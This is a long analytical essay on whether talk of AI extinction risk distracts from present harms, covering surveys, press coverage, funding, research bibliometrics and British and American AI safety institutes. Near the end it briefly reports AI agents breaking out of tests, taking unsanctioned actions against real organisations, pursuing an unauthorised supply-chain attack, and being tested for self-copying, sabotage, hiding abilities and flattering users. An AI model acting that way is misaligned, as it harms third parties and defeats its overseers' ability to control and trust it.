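A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly accepts that the experiments are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals from present harms. But it considers the question of whether such talk diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

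An analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023 looked at behaviour outside the laboratory, using five indicators: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. Its author works in AI governance and disclosed being closer to people who focus on extinction than to those who focus on current harms.

Interest in extinction risk rose sharply between March and May 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared. One analysis compared Google searches before and after for 14 topics, people and organisations, including "algorithmic bias", Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute. Searches for 11 of them rose. Several critics, including Bender, also began to gain Twitter followers faster.

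But ChatGPT had made people more curious about everything related to AI, so the author also used a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI. In this model, interest in extinction had no clear effect on searches for ten of the 14. Searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose with interest in extinction. For each standard deviation of extra interest in extinction, searches for "copyright" fell by about 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" by about 0.1.

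These results are weak evidence against distraction, as the author admits. The model makes the unlikely assumption that no hidden factor affected both kinds of search. "Copyright" also covers much that has nothing to do with AI. The follower counts are ambiguous too, because someone who followed Bender in May 2023 may have wanted to read her attacks on predictions of doom and had no interest in wage theft.

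People who want to prevent extinction have their own reason to study public concern, because they want to know how to win support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people take action, such as signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling.

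Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

The method only ranks messages against each other, so a theme could come last and still worry people. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health, and a badly chosen message could have done the same to existential risk. But the researchers had little reason to want this result. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, and they say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

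Their search data also suggest that interest in present harms can increase interest in extinction. In August 2025, when the press was covering the death of Adam Raine, searches for "AI extinction" rose, although searches for "AI suicide" rose much more. The Bletchley Park summit had little effect on searches for "AI extinction".

If warnings of extinction are so poor at moving people to act, they seem unlikely to have taken much public support away from campaigns about jobs or children. They can still attract attention, though, and one in September 2026 attracted a great deal.

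### Press coverage

On 9 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Jacob Coxon had resigned and that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had publicly agreed with him. Coxon's post on X drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company for money.

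The agent incidents of that summer had drawn much less interest. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says Coxon made people notice worrying developments that "on their own didn't capture the world's attention".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this shows how a warped media environment gives extinction more attention than better-grounded dangers. They believe people worry about AI when a pollster asks but seldom think about it otherwise. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The summer's hacks, which are harder to grasp than the prospect of everyone dying, did little to change that.

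Warnings of extinction were not new, but Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why this one spread. First, people in AI safety were already anxious about the summer's incidents and ready to talk to journalists as soon as there was a news story. Second, the public learned that many executives think AI could well destroy humanity and are racing to build it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe the response was a coordinated campaign.

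Their explanation is plausible, but the difference in coverage is weak evidence for the distraction claim. The agent incidents are not the kind of harm that Hanna and Bender write about. People who fear extinction regard the incidents as some of their best evidence, and many were frustrated that the public took so little notice. One AI safety story got much more coverage than another, but we can't infer from that what happened to stories about wrongful arrests or wage theft.

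The resignation may even have drawn more attention to the earlier story. Mint's article on Coxon reminded readers that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of models breaking out of tests or getting into real computer systems, so a reader who had missed the hacks in August could have learned about them in September.

No one seems to have published a count of articles about the resignation, the agent incidents or present harms over these weeks. Views on X can't replace one, because they include people who scrolled past the post and don't measure what newspapers left out. A count would also need to distinguish the number of articles on a subject from their share of the total. For example, newspapers might run 100 articles about AI in August, ten of them about extinction, and 200 in September, half of them about extinction. Critics could then cite the fall in the share of articles on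 other subjects, from 90% to 50%, while defenders could cite the rise in their number, from 90 to 100.

Prospect, a British magazine, objected more to whom journalists treated as experts than to the amount of coverage. It complained that most journalists assumed the people who build a technology must know best, and so did not question the basis of Coxon's and Hubinger's claims. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Bender told the magazine that journalists ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

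*Nature* had made the same complaint three years earlier. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that technology executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful, and would be prominent whatever the subject. They point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks of their products.

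That reply is stronger against *Nature* than against *Prospect*. Reporters listened to Coxon, a junior researcher, because he had worked inside the companies, not because he had wealth or power. His experience there is a good reason to believe him about what his colleagues fear, but a weaker reason to believe the fear is justified. An expert on labour law or policing may know far more than he does about the harms AI already causes. To find out whether such experts lost airtime, someone would have to count whom journalists quoted before and after his resignation, and nobody appears to have done so.

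### Research money

The Effective Altruism Forum analysis has the most direct evidence on grants, though it is limited. It looked at the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics organisations, and three of the groups they support. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the surge of interest in extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much a year. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, but didn't say when they would spend it.

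These organisations were not losing their funding in 2023. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have made some of its decisions before extinction was in the news. Three recipients are also too few to represent a field. And the analysis ends before most of the growth in Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety, so it can't show how other funders responded to that growth.

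Even complete figures on grants might not show whether work on extinction takes money from work on present harms. Funding for AI ethics could have grown by 50% when it would otherwise have doubled. Money for work on extinction could also have come from donors who would never have paid for an audit of hiring software. The most useful records would come from foundations, universities and government research councils that fund both kinds of work from one budget. If these funders cut spending on present harms and gave their increased spending on extinction as the reason, critics would have a strong case.

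Swoboda and colleagues formalise the distraction argument and find it largely unsupported, but they concede there may be some trade-offs between categories of risk. A researcher worried about current harms might want to remove biased and toxic material from a model's training data, while someone else might think this would do nothing to make a superintelligence safe. A company with one team for both problems would have to choose which to work on.

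They also answer *Nature*'s charge that talk of doom attracts investment to AI companies. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. It was impressive enough to attract investors and to frighten people, so investment and fear would have grown together even if neither caused the other.

### Legislative time

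The claim about legislators matters most to Hanna and Bender, and the evidence on it is mainly examples. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which came a few months after the extinction statement and still covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also mention that in 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that the vetoed bill could hold back innovation and overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised systems.

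The Effective Altruism Forum analysis also lists bipartisan bills that members of Congress introduced between June and November 2023, on subjects such as privacy, workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that putting hypothetical harms first would shift legislators' attention, but she called Biden's order "quite comprehensive".

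Swoboda and colleagues rely on the forum analysis for much of their case, so the two sources are not independent. One of the colleagues, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Neither point makes their examples wrong. Narayanan, who has no sympathy for predictions of extinction, came to a similar conclusion. In 2025 he said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

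These examples refute the idea that politicians who take extinction seriously stop caring about anything else, but they can't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Introducing a bill takes little effort compared with getting it through committee, and the California legislature spent time on the catastrophic-risk bill, which Newsom then vetoed. Hearings on that bill could have delayed others, or they could have made legislators more interested in AI generally. To find out, researchers would need to compare records of hearings, staff time and amendments from legislatures where extinction was a prominent issue with those from legislatures where it wasn't.

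The two sets of concerns compete less when the same law would help with both. Trippenbach and colleagues think public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which might also help prevent a catastrophe. They warn that legislators may instead settle for shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots. Those would protect some children without giving regulators any way to examine the most powerful models.

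Other measures help one cause but do little for the other. A ban on training very large models would not help someone misidentified by a face recognition system, and a right to appeal against an automated benefits decision would not stop an AI from escaping its developers' control. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, warns against rules of the first kind in *Prospect*, arguing that regulating "around a future fantasy" means giving up on governing existing technology.

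Environmental policy offers an ambiguous precedent. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, but climate change gets more attention at international meetings, which could be called a distraction. However, rich countries mostly began to deal with climate change after they had reduced their air pollution, and many measures against one also reduce the other. According to the forum analysis, the comparison does not settle the question without a close look at the details.

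The same author came to think that the argument about distraction was unimportant, because it would disappear if people agreed on how large the risks were. That is only partly right, since extinction could still take legislators' time away from present harms even if everyone agreed that it was the larger danger.

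## What does published AI safety research cover, and how separate is it from AI ethics?

Grants and legislators' time are hard to trace, but anyone can count published research papers. These counts show that peer-reviewed safety research is mostly about ordinary engineering problems, yet the people who write it seldom work with people in AI ethics.

### A review of 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tested the common idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two large databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, and finished on 1 November 2023. A paper had to match three groups of words in its title, abstract or keywords:

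- A term for AI, such as "machine learning".
- A word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align".
- A word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete".

This produced 2,666 papers. The databases leave out most preprints (papers posted online before peer review), so Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found another 117 papers by tracing links from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems*. They then dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give safety as a clear motive or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, which they sorted by the risk each one addressed. The table lists the risks from most to least common.

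| Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Wrongly labelled training data makes a classifier unreliable |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell why a model reached its decision |
| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what a system is supposed to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot tries something dangerous while learning |
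| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters an image slightly to fool a model |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent tampers with its own reward or resists correction |

The few papers that discuss existential risk directly are in the last and smallest group. The most common kind of research was developing and testing an algorithm, such as a classifier that tolerates bad data, followed by simulating agents that learn to act within limits. About one paper in ten offered an algorithm with a mathematical proof, often without any experiment.

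Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the kind of engineering that made aircraft and nuclear power safer, though they still think existential risk deserves study. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published in Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh warns that a narrow image of the field sidelines engineers who are fixing today's systems and makes practical lawmakers wary of what might sound like science fiction.

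The search terms probably explain much of this result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, and a researcher who stops a few wrong labels from spoiling a model will naturally use it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did require a safety motive, but the largest group in their table is the one that a search for "robust" would find. Many of the researchers in that group may never have called their field "AI safety".

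Much of the work by people who fear extinction appears on company websites and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out the forums and could have missed important preprints. At most 117 of the 383 papers, under a third, came from the part of the search designed to find preprints. Ahmed and colleagues' study of the AI safety community instead leaned towards people concerned with existential risk.

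The review's search terms also didn't include "fair", "bias" or "privacy". Chen and colleagues, whose own definition of AI safety covers fairness, list the review as dealing with reliability but not ethical or wider social questions. The review is therefore good evidence that researchers do a lot of peer-reviewed work on making AI reliable, but it doesn't show that AI safety research covers what AI ethics researchers care about.

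### What the papers are about

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a much narrower definition. They used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. To count as safety, a paper had to be about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. General reliability work went into a separate category.

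Even so, few of the 2,182 safety papers they found were directly about catastrophe. Only 28 (1.3%) dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Papers on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red teaming and alignment training made up 72%.

This doesn't show that few of the authors worry about catastrophe, since Critch and Krueger noticed that researchers with that worry often justify their work by its more immediate uses. Silva and Oduro also assigned each paper only one main topic and left out workshops, preprints and company reports.

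The safety papers also rarely mentioned present harms. Only 11% of their abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers' abstracts. This comparison is a little unfair to the safety papers because Silva and Oduro didn't count catastrophic risk as harm to people, so a paper about preventing human extinction could fall among the other 89%.

Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because the definitions put most work on social bias under ethics, so Silva and Oduro also looked at the words authors used. Among 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others were about safety measures themselves, such as toxic-language filters that harm speakers of African American English.

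Silva and Oduro draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the well-being of a white, bourgeois man as if it were everyone's. They conclude that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not how severely. Their counts show that safety papers hardly discuss racism, but don't establish the reason. Severity could still explain it, because a field that considered only events with millions of deaths would leave out most discrimination, whoever suffered it. A better test would compare how researchers treat equally severe harms to different groups.

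The growth in safety papers is also relevant to the distraction claim. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers, and overtook ethics papers. But ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all papers rose slightly. Their share fell to 4.2% at the machine learning and language conferences, which gives the critics some support. Nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the growth in safety research.

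Such totals depend heavily on definitions. *Brainrot* (2026) reports about 600 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025, whereas Silva and Oduro found only 160 in 2023. *Brainrot* also shows that researchers have almost ignored one present harm. Of 18,000 papers in 2025, just ten were about threats to mental abilities or health, such as addiction to AI or losing skills by relying on it.

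### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, it found 1,178 on safety and reliability. The study divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a company that employed two of the four authors got credit for half a paper.

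The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for risks that arise once people use a system, and found them in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. On misinformation, for example, the companies published the equivalent of eight papers and the universities 53. Neither group published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued over such harms.

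Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an "x-risk" (existential risk) ideology, but their counts can't be used to distinguish between the two. Their "alignment" category includes both making a chatbot helpful and studying whether a model would seek power, so a company could fund such work to please customers, to prevent an AI takeover, or both. Companies may also study their products without publishing the results, especially results that could be used against them in court.

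Companies publish fewer papers than universities, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the six universities. Someone who knows the field from its most cited papers will therefore see a lot of alignment research and relatively little of the work on noisy data that dominates Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review.

Strauss and colleagues didn't include nonprofits such as FAR.AI, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count of what safety nonprofits produce. This gap is serious because critics' claims about longtermist funding are mostly about these organisations.

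### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking" and "testing") or 102 ethics keywords (such as "racial bias" and "deepfakes"). Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was neither AI safety nor AI ethics, which left 6,442.

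They then gave each paper a score of *s*/(*s* + *e*), where *s* is the number of safety keywords it matched and *e* the number of ethics keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They labelled papers that scored 1 "pure safety", those that scored 0 "pure ethics" and the rest "mixed". They labelled authors the same way, using the combined scores of each author's papers.

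A small invented network shows what they measured. Ana, Ben and Cora work on safety, while Dan, Ella and Finn work on ethics. Six pairs have written papers together:

- Within safety: Ana and Ben, Ana and Cora, Ben and Cora.
- Within ethics: Dan and Ella, Ella and Finn.
- Across the two fields: Cora and Dan.

Homophily is the share of ties that connect people in the same group. Here it is five of the six ties, or 83%. The shortest path between two people is the smallest number of ties that links them. Ana is one tie from Ben but four from Finn, since the path runs through Cora, Dan and Ella. The tie between Cora and Dan is the only one connecting the two fields, so if either of them left, there would be no path across.

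Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1% in the real network, compared with about 50% if researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field. They therefore strongly tend to write papers with others in their own field.

The overall figure is higher than the figure for either community alone (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) because a tie between the two communities lowers both of their figures but counts only once in the total. In the invented network, safety researchers have four ties, three of them within safety (75%), and ethics researchers have three ties, two of them within ethics (67%). The tie between Cora and Dan is included in both counts. The real figures are consistent with about 47 of every 100 ties being within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two.

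That arithmetic allows for only two groups, yet 51% of the authors in the network are "mixed". Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they treated these authors when calculating homophily. If they had left mixed authors out, no tie could cross between the fields, because a paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. This assumes that the ties come from the same 6,442 papers. The 17 crossing ties therefore suggest that Roytburg and Miller assigned at least some mixed authors to one side. If so, they calculated the 83.1% by counting some people who work in both fields as if they belonged to one.

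The mixed authors also make the two communities look less separate, since more than half of the people in the network have used vocabulary from both fields. But keywords classify papers crudely. A paper on jailbreaking that mentions misinformation counts as mixed even if its author has no interest in ethics, and a paper that matches only one keyword automatically counts as pure.

Roytburg and Miller also dropped everyone with only one paper, which removed 78% of the authors and left 4,564. This was reasonable, because someone with a single paper is usually "pure" by default and could make the communities look more separate than they are. But it also excludes most newcomers, who might be the first to work across the divide.

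Roytburg and Miller's other findings are weaker evidence of a divide. The researchers checked these findings by randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels while keeping the network the same.

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest paths between the fields that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
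| Pairs of one safety and one ethics author within five ties of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The abstract states that 5% of *papers* account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, and the version published in July 2026 repeats this, but the detailed results are about 5% of *authors*. More importantly, the figure is nearly as high when the labels are assigned at random. A few well-connected people link most of the others in this network, so we can learn very little about safety and ethics from the concentration.

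The last row shows that authors in different fields are farther apart than chance would predict. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were within five ties of each other, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors. A typical ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five ties of a given safety author than of another ethics author. AI ethics looks like a loosely connected group rather than a closed one.

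### How both findings can be true

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe the topics researchers write about, while Roytburg and Miller describe who writes papers together, so their findings can both be true. A field can cover many topics even if its specialists rarely collaborate. Economists study both taxes and marriage, for example, but an expert on one may never write a paper with an expert on the other.

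The two studies also use similarly broad ideas of safety. Silva and Oduro reclassified 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers and agreed with 81% of the "ethics" labels but only 27% of the "safety" labels. They put another 31% of the "safety" papers under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. Many of the people Roytburg and Miller count as safety researchers therefore do the kind of engineering found throughout Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. The gap is at least partly between people who make models reliable and people who study fairness, so it doesn't measure how far ethicists are from people who fear extinction.

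We can't tell whether 83.1% is unusual without the same figure for other pairs of specialities. Privacy and fairness researchers, for example, may also write few papers together, though both groups count as AI ethics here. Co-authorship also misses people who read and use each other's work, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge.

One study attributes the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research partly to separate conferences, and recommends joint tracks and workshops. Yet Silva and Oduro found that 66% of ethics papers appeared at the same machine learning and language conferences that published 97% of safety papers. Sharing a conference evidently isn't enough to make safety and ethics researchers write together. Funding and university departments may matter more, but neither study measured them.

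## What have governments meant by "safety" in their AI institutes and summits?

Governments have used "safety" for AI in several senses since 2023, sometimes within one document. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the summit held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November that year, the UK government admitted that there was no settled definition and proposed "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological or economic. This definition is very close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception.

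### The Bletchley summit

The agenda was much narrower than the definition. Officials focused the summit mainly on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best at the time, and on two kinds of risk. These were misuse, such as a terrorist getting help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. Officials wrote that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation also mattered, but that other forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were better suited to address them.

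Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners criticised it in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) organised the letter with two groups that campaign on data and digital rights. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, lists Mozilla and the main American union federation among the signatories. They called the summit a closed-door event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. They wanted attention for people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm or whom lenders profile by postcode. Amnesty International (2023), which also signed, separately urged the government not to be led by "speculative discourses".

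The complaint about speculation is only partly fair. Loss of control, one of the summit's two main topics, was speculative, but the other was misuse, and criminals were already trying out chatbots for cyberattacks. The UK government had also prepared a discussion paper that covered social harms, and its statement after the event mentions a substantive discussion of AI's wider effects on society. But participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that the summit had moved long-term risks to the front of the discussion, though it considered the event a substantive contribution overall.

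Some critics had already objected to the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, calling "frontier model" a moving target that excludes existing models from regulation. That July, four AI companies had defined frontier models as those that *exceed* the abilities of the most advanced existing models, which does exclude everything already on sale. The British definition used "match or exceed", so it included the best models already in use. It still left out most of the hiring and lending software that worried the letter's signatories.

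The government was proposing a division of labour, which can work if someone does the rest, but Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group doubted that anyone was. Sunak held no comparable summit on public bodies' use of automated decisions, which Burke said was already exposing British citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

The letter's other complaint, about who was invited, has better support. The summit had room for about 100 people. The government chose partners for four official events before the summit: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK. The first three represent scholars and the last represents technology companies, so none of them speaks for workers or for people whom software has misjudged. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a round table with civil-society groups, and members of the public could send in questions, but the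 signatories wanted a much larger role, with an equal say in the decisions.

They argued in the letter that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", so they were asking the government to start with present harms, not to ignore the future. The summit's organisers could have tested this claim by asking which rules for today's systems would also help with more powerful ones, but they had already sent most of today's problems to other forums.

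### What the first institutes set out to do

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) that same month. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its mission was to make sure that sudden progress in AI didn't take Britain or the rest of humanity by surprise. It would test models but not regulate companies or declare any model safe. Its first tests would probably cover four areas:

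- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model helps people commit cybercrime, obtain weapons or run disinformation campaigns.
- **Societal impacts:** privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, among others.
- **Safety and security of systems:** how easily someone can get past a model's safeguards.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or resist intervention.

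On paper, the institute gave discrimination the same standing as loss of control. Its possible research projects included ways to check training data for bias and to stop personalised assistants from showing people only what they already agree with. Donelan acknowledged in her foreword that some risks were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising".

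The plan soon became narrower. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth 2024), a progress report by the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, still listed societal impacts among four areas of testing in February 2024. But he described this area as how interacting with AI systems affects people and what tasks they use them for. He didn't mention bias or discrimination. In testing for misuse, the institute would concentrate on chemical, biological and cyber capabilities.

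The leadership changed in those months too. Hogarth announced that Geoffrey Irving, who had led a team working on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would become research directors. Summerfield would run the work on societal impacts. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in algorithmic bias, had been announced as a research director in October, but she and the institute had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", partly so she could continue her own projects. One appointment that didn't go ahead is weak evidence of a policy, but it left the institute without the director best known for the subjects in the open letter.

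AISI's published work followed the shorter list. According to its blog, its first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the abilities of AI agents, and safeguards. That August it announced research on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. This research concentrated on loss of control and dealt with models more advanced than any that existed. A critic could reasonably call the safety-case research speculative, but not the tests behind the May results, because the institute ran them on models that companies had already built.

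The American institute began with a broader aim. Kamala Harris, then vice president, gave a speech on "the full spectrum of AI risk" on the first day of the Bletchley summit. The United States put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops technical standards. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes a remit covering national security, public safety and individual rights. Nextgov's *NIST's new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024) reports that the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, wanted it to focus on monitoring AI-generated content, which was already a problem.

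The U.S. institute also did the same kind of testing as Britain's. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of 2024 the two countries' institutes had jointly tested a model from each company.

Chen, the critic of the "AI safety" label at Data & Society, thought a broad official definition had its own danger. Chen compared it with the "right to safety and security" that President Truman's administration promoted after the Second World War to protect Black Americans from white mobs. The political scientist Naomi Murakawa argues that by condemning "lawless" violence, the administration helped to legitimise lawful violence, and that reformers modernised police bureaucracy instead of limiting what the police could do. Chen feared that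 AI safety would likewise become a routine of audits. The institutes' early record partly fits this fear. Both mostly measured what models could do and neither questioned whether anyone should build them, though neither had the legal power to do much else.

### From safety to security in Britain

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would research criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The announcement also said the institute's work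 "won't change".

Ten days later, in a written statement called *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle wrote that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". His claim doesn't match the plan of November 2023, which named biased outputs and systemic discrimination as subjects for early tests. It is much closer to what the institute had published. None of the about 25 posts on its blog before the renaming, or the roughly 70 between then and late October 2026, mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. A post might discuss bias without saying so in its summary, and the institute may have done work it didn't blog about. Even so, Kyle seems to have abandoned a stated plan more than work the institute was already doing.

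A promise can still be useful to people outside government. Before the renaming, a member of parliament could have asked why the institute hadn't published the discrimination tests it had said it was likely to run. Afterwards, a minister could reply that discrimination was outside the institute's remit.

In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees his department, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of the department dealt with bias. He pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports sociotechnical remedies for discrimination, and to work on AI assurance, which helps organisations adopt AI responsibly. Neither obviously replaces a team that can test the most advanced models before release. But a lender's scoring software may have nothing to do with those models, and a different office could be better placed to examine it.

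The change was narrower than some observers thought. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would no longer study the spread of disinformation, but the official announcement mentioned only bias and freedom of speech. techUK (2025) noted in May that the institute was still investigating whether AI could disrupt society or manipulate people's opinions. The institute later published a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, large experiments on how AI persuades people, and work on models that flatter their users. Posts labelled "Human Influence" made up about the same share of its blog before the renaming (one post) as after it (four posts).

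The institute also kept working on loss of control. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He said his scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. They have since tested whether models can copy themselves, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities from testers. In February 2026 the institute announced grants for 60 alignment projects, under a programme whose total funding had reached £27 million.

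So Britain gave up the word "safety" but kept nearly everything that people who fear extinction had meant by it. It formally dropped the subject that AI ethics researchers had most wanted it to include. Kyle also borrowed their contrast between distant and present dangers. He listed AI-written malware, deepfake fraud that cost one victim $25 million, and people using AI to help plan violence, and called these "real, tangible harms, happening right now". These are present harms, but the signatories of the 2023 letter meant different ones.

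Cyber research has grown the most. About a dozen of the institute's blog posts in 2026 concern hacking, including tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. During one of its routine cyber tests that year, the institute found that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. A follow-up on 23 October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain. Although these incidents happened at a security institute, it classed them as alignment failures.

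### How the United States dropped the word

The American changes went further and began with the staff. In February 2025, when NIST expected large job cuts, Axios (2025) quoted two critics who wanted the government to keep its experts whatever its policy. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that losing them would undermine American leadership in AI. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official, advised the new administration to keep the nonpartisan technical staff even if it wanted a different mission. Both defended the institute by appealing to the administration's own priorities and said little about rights or extinction.

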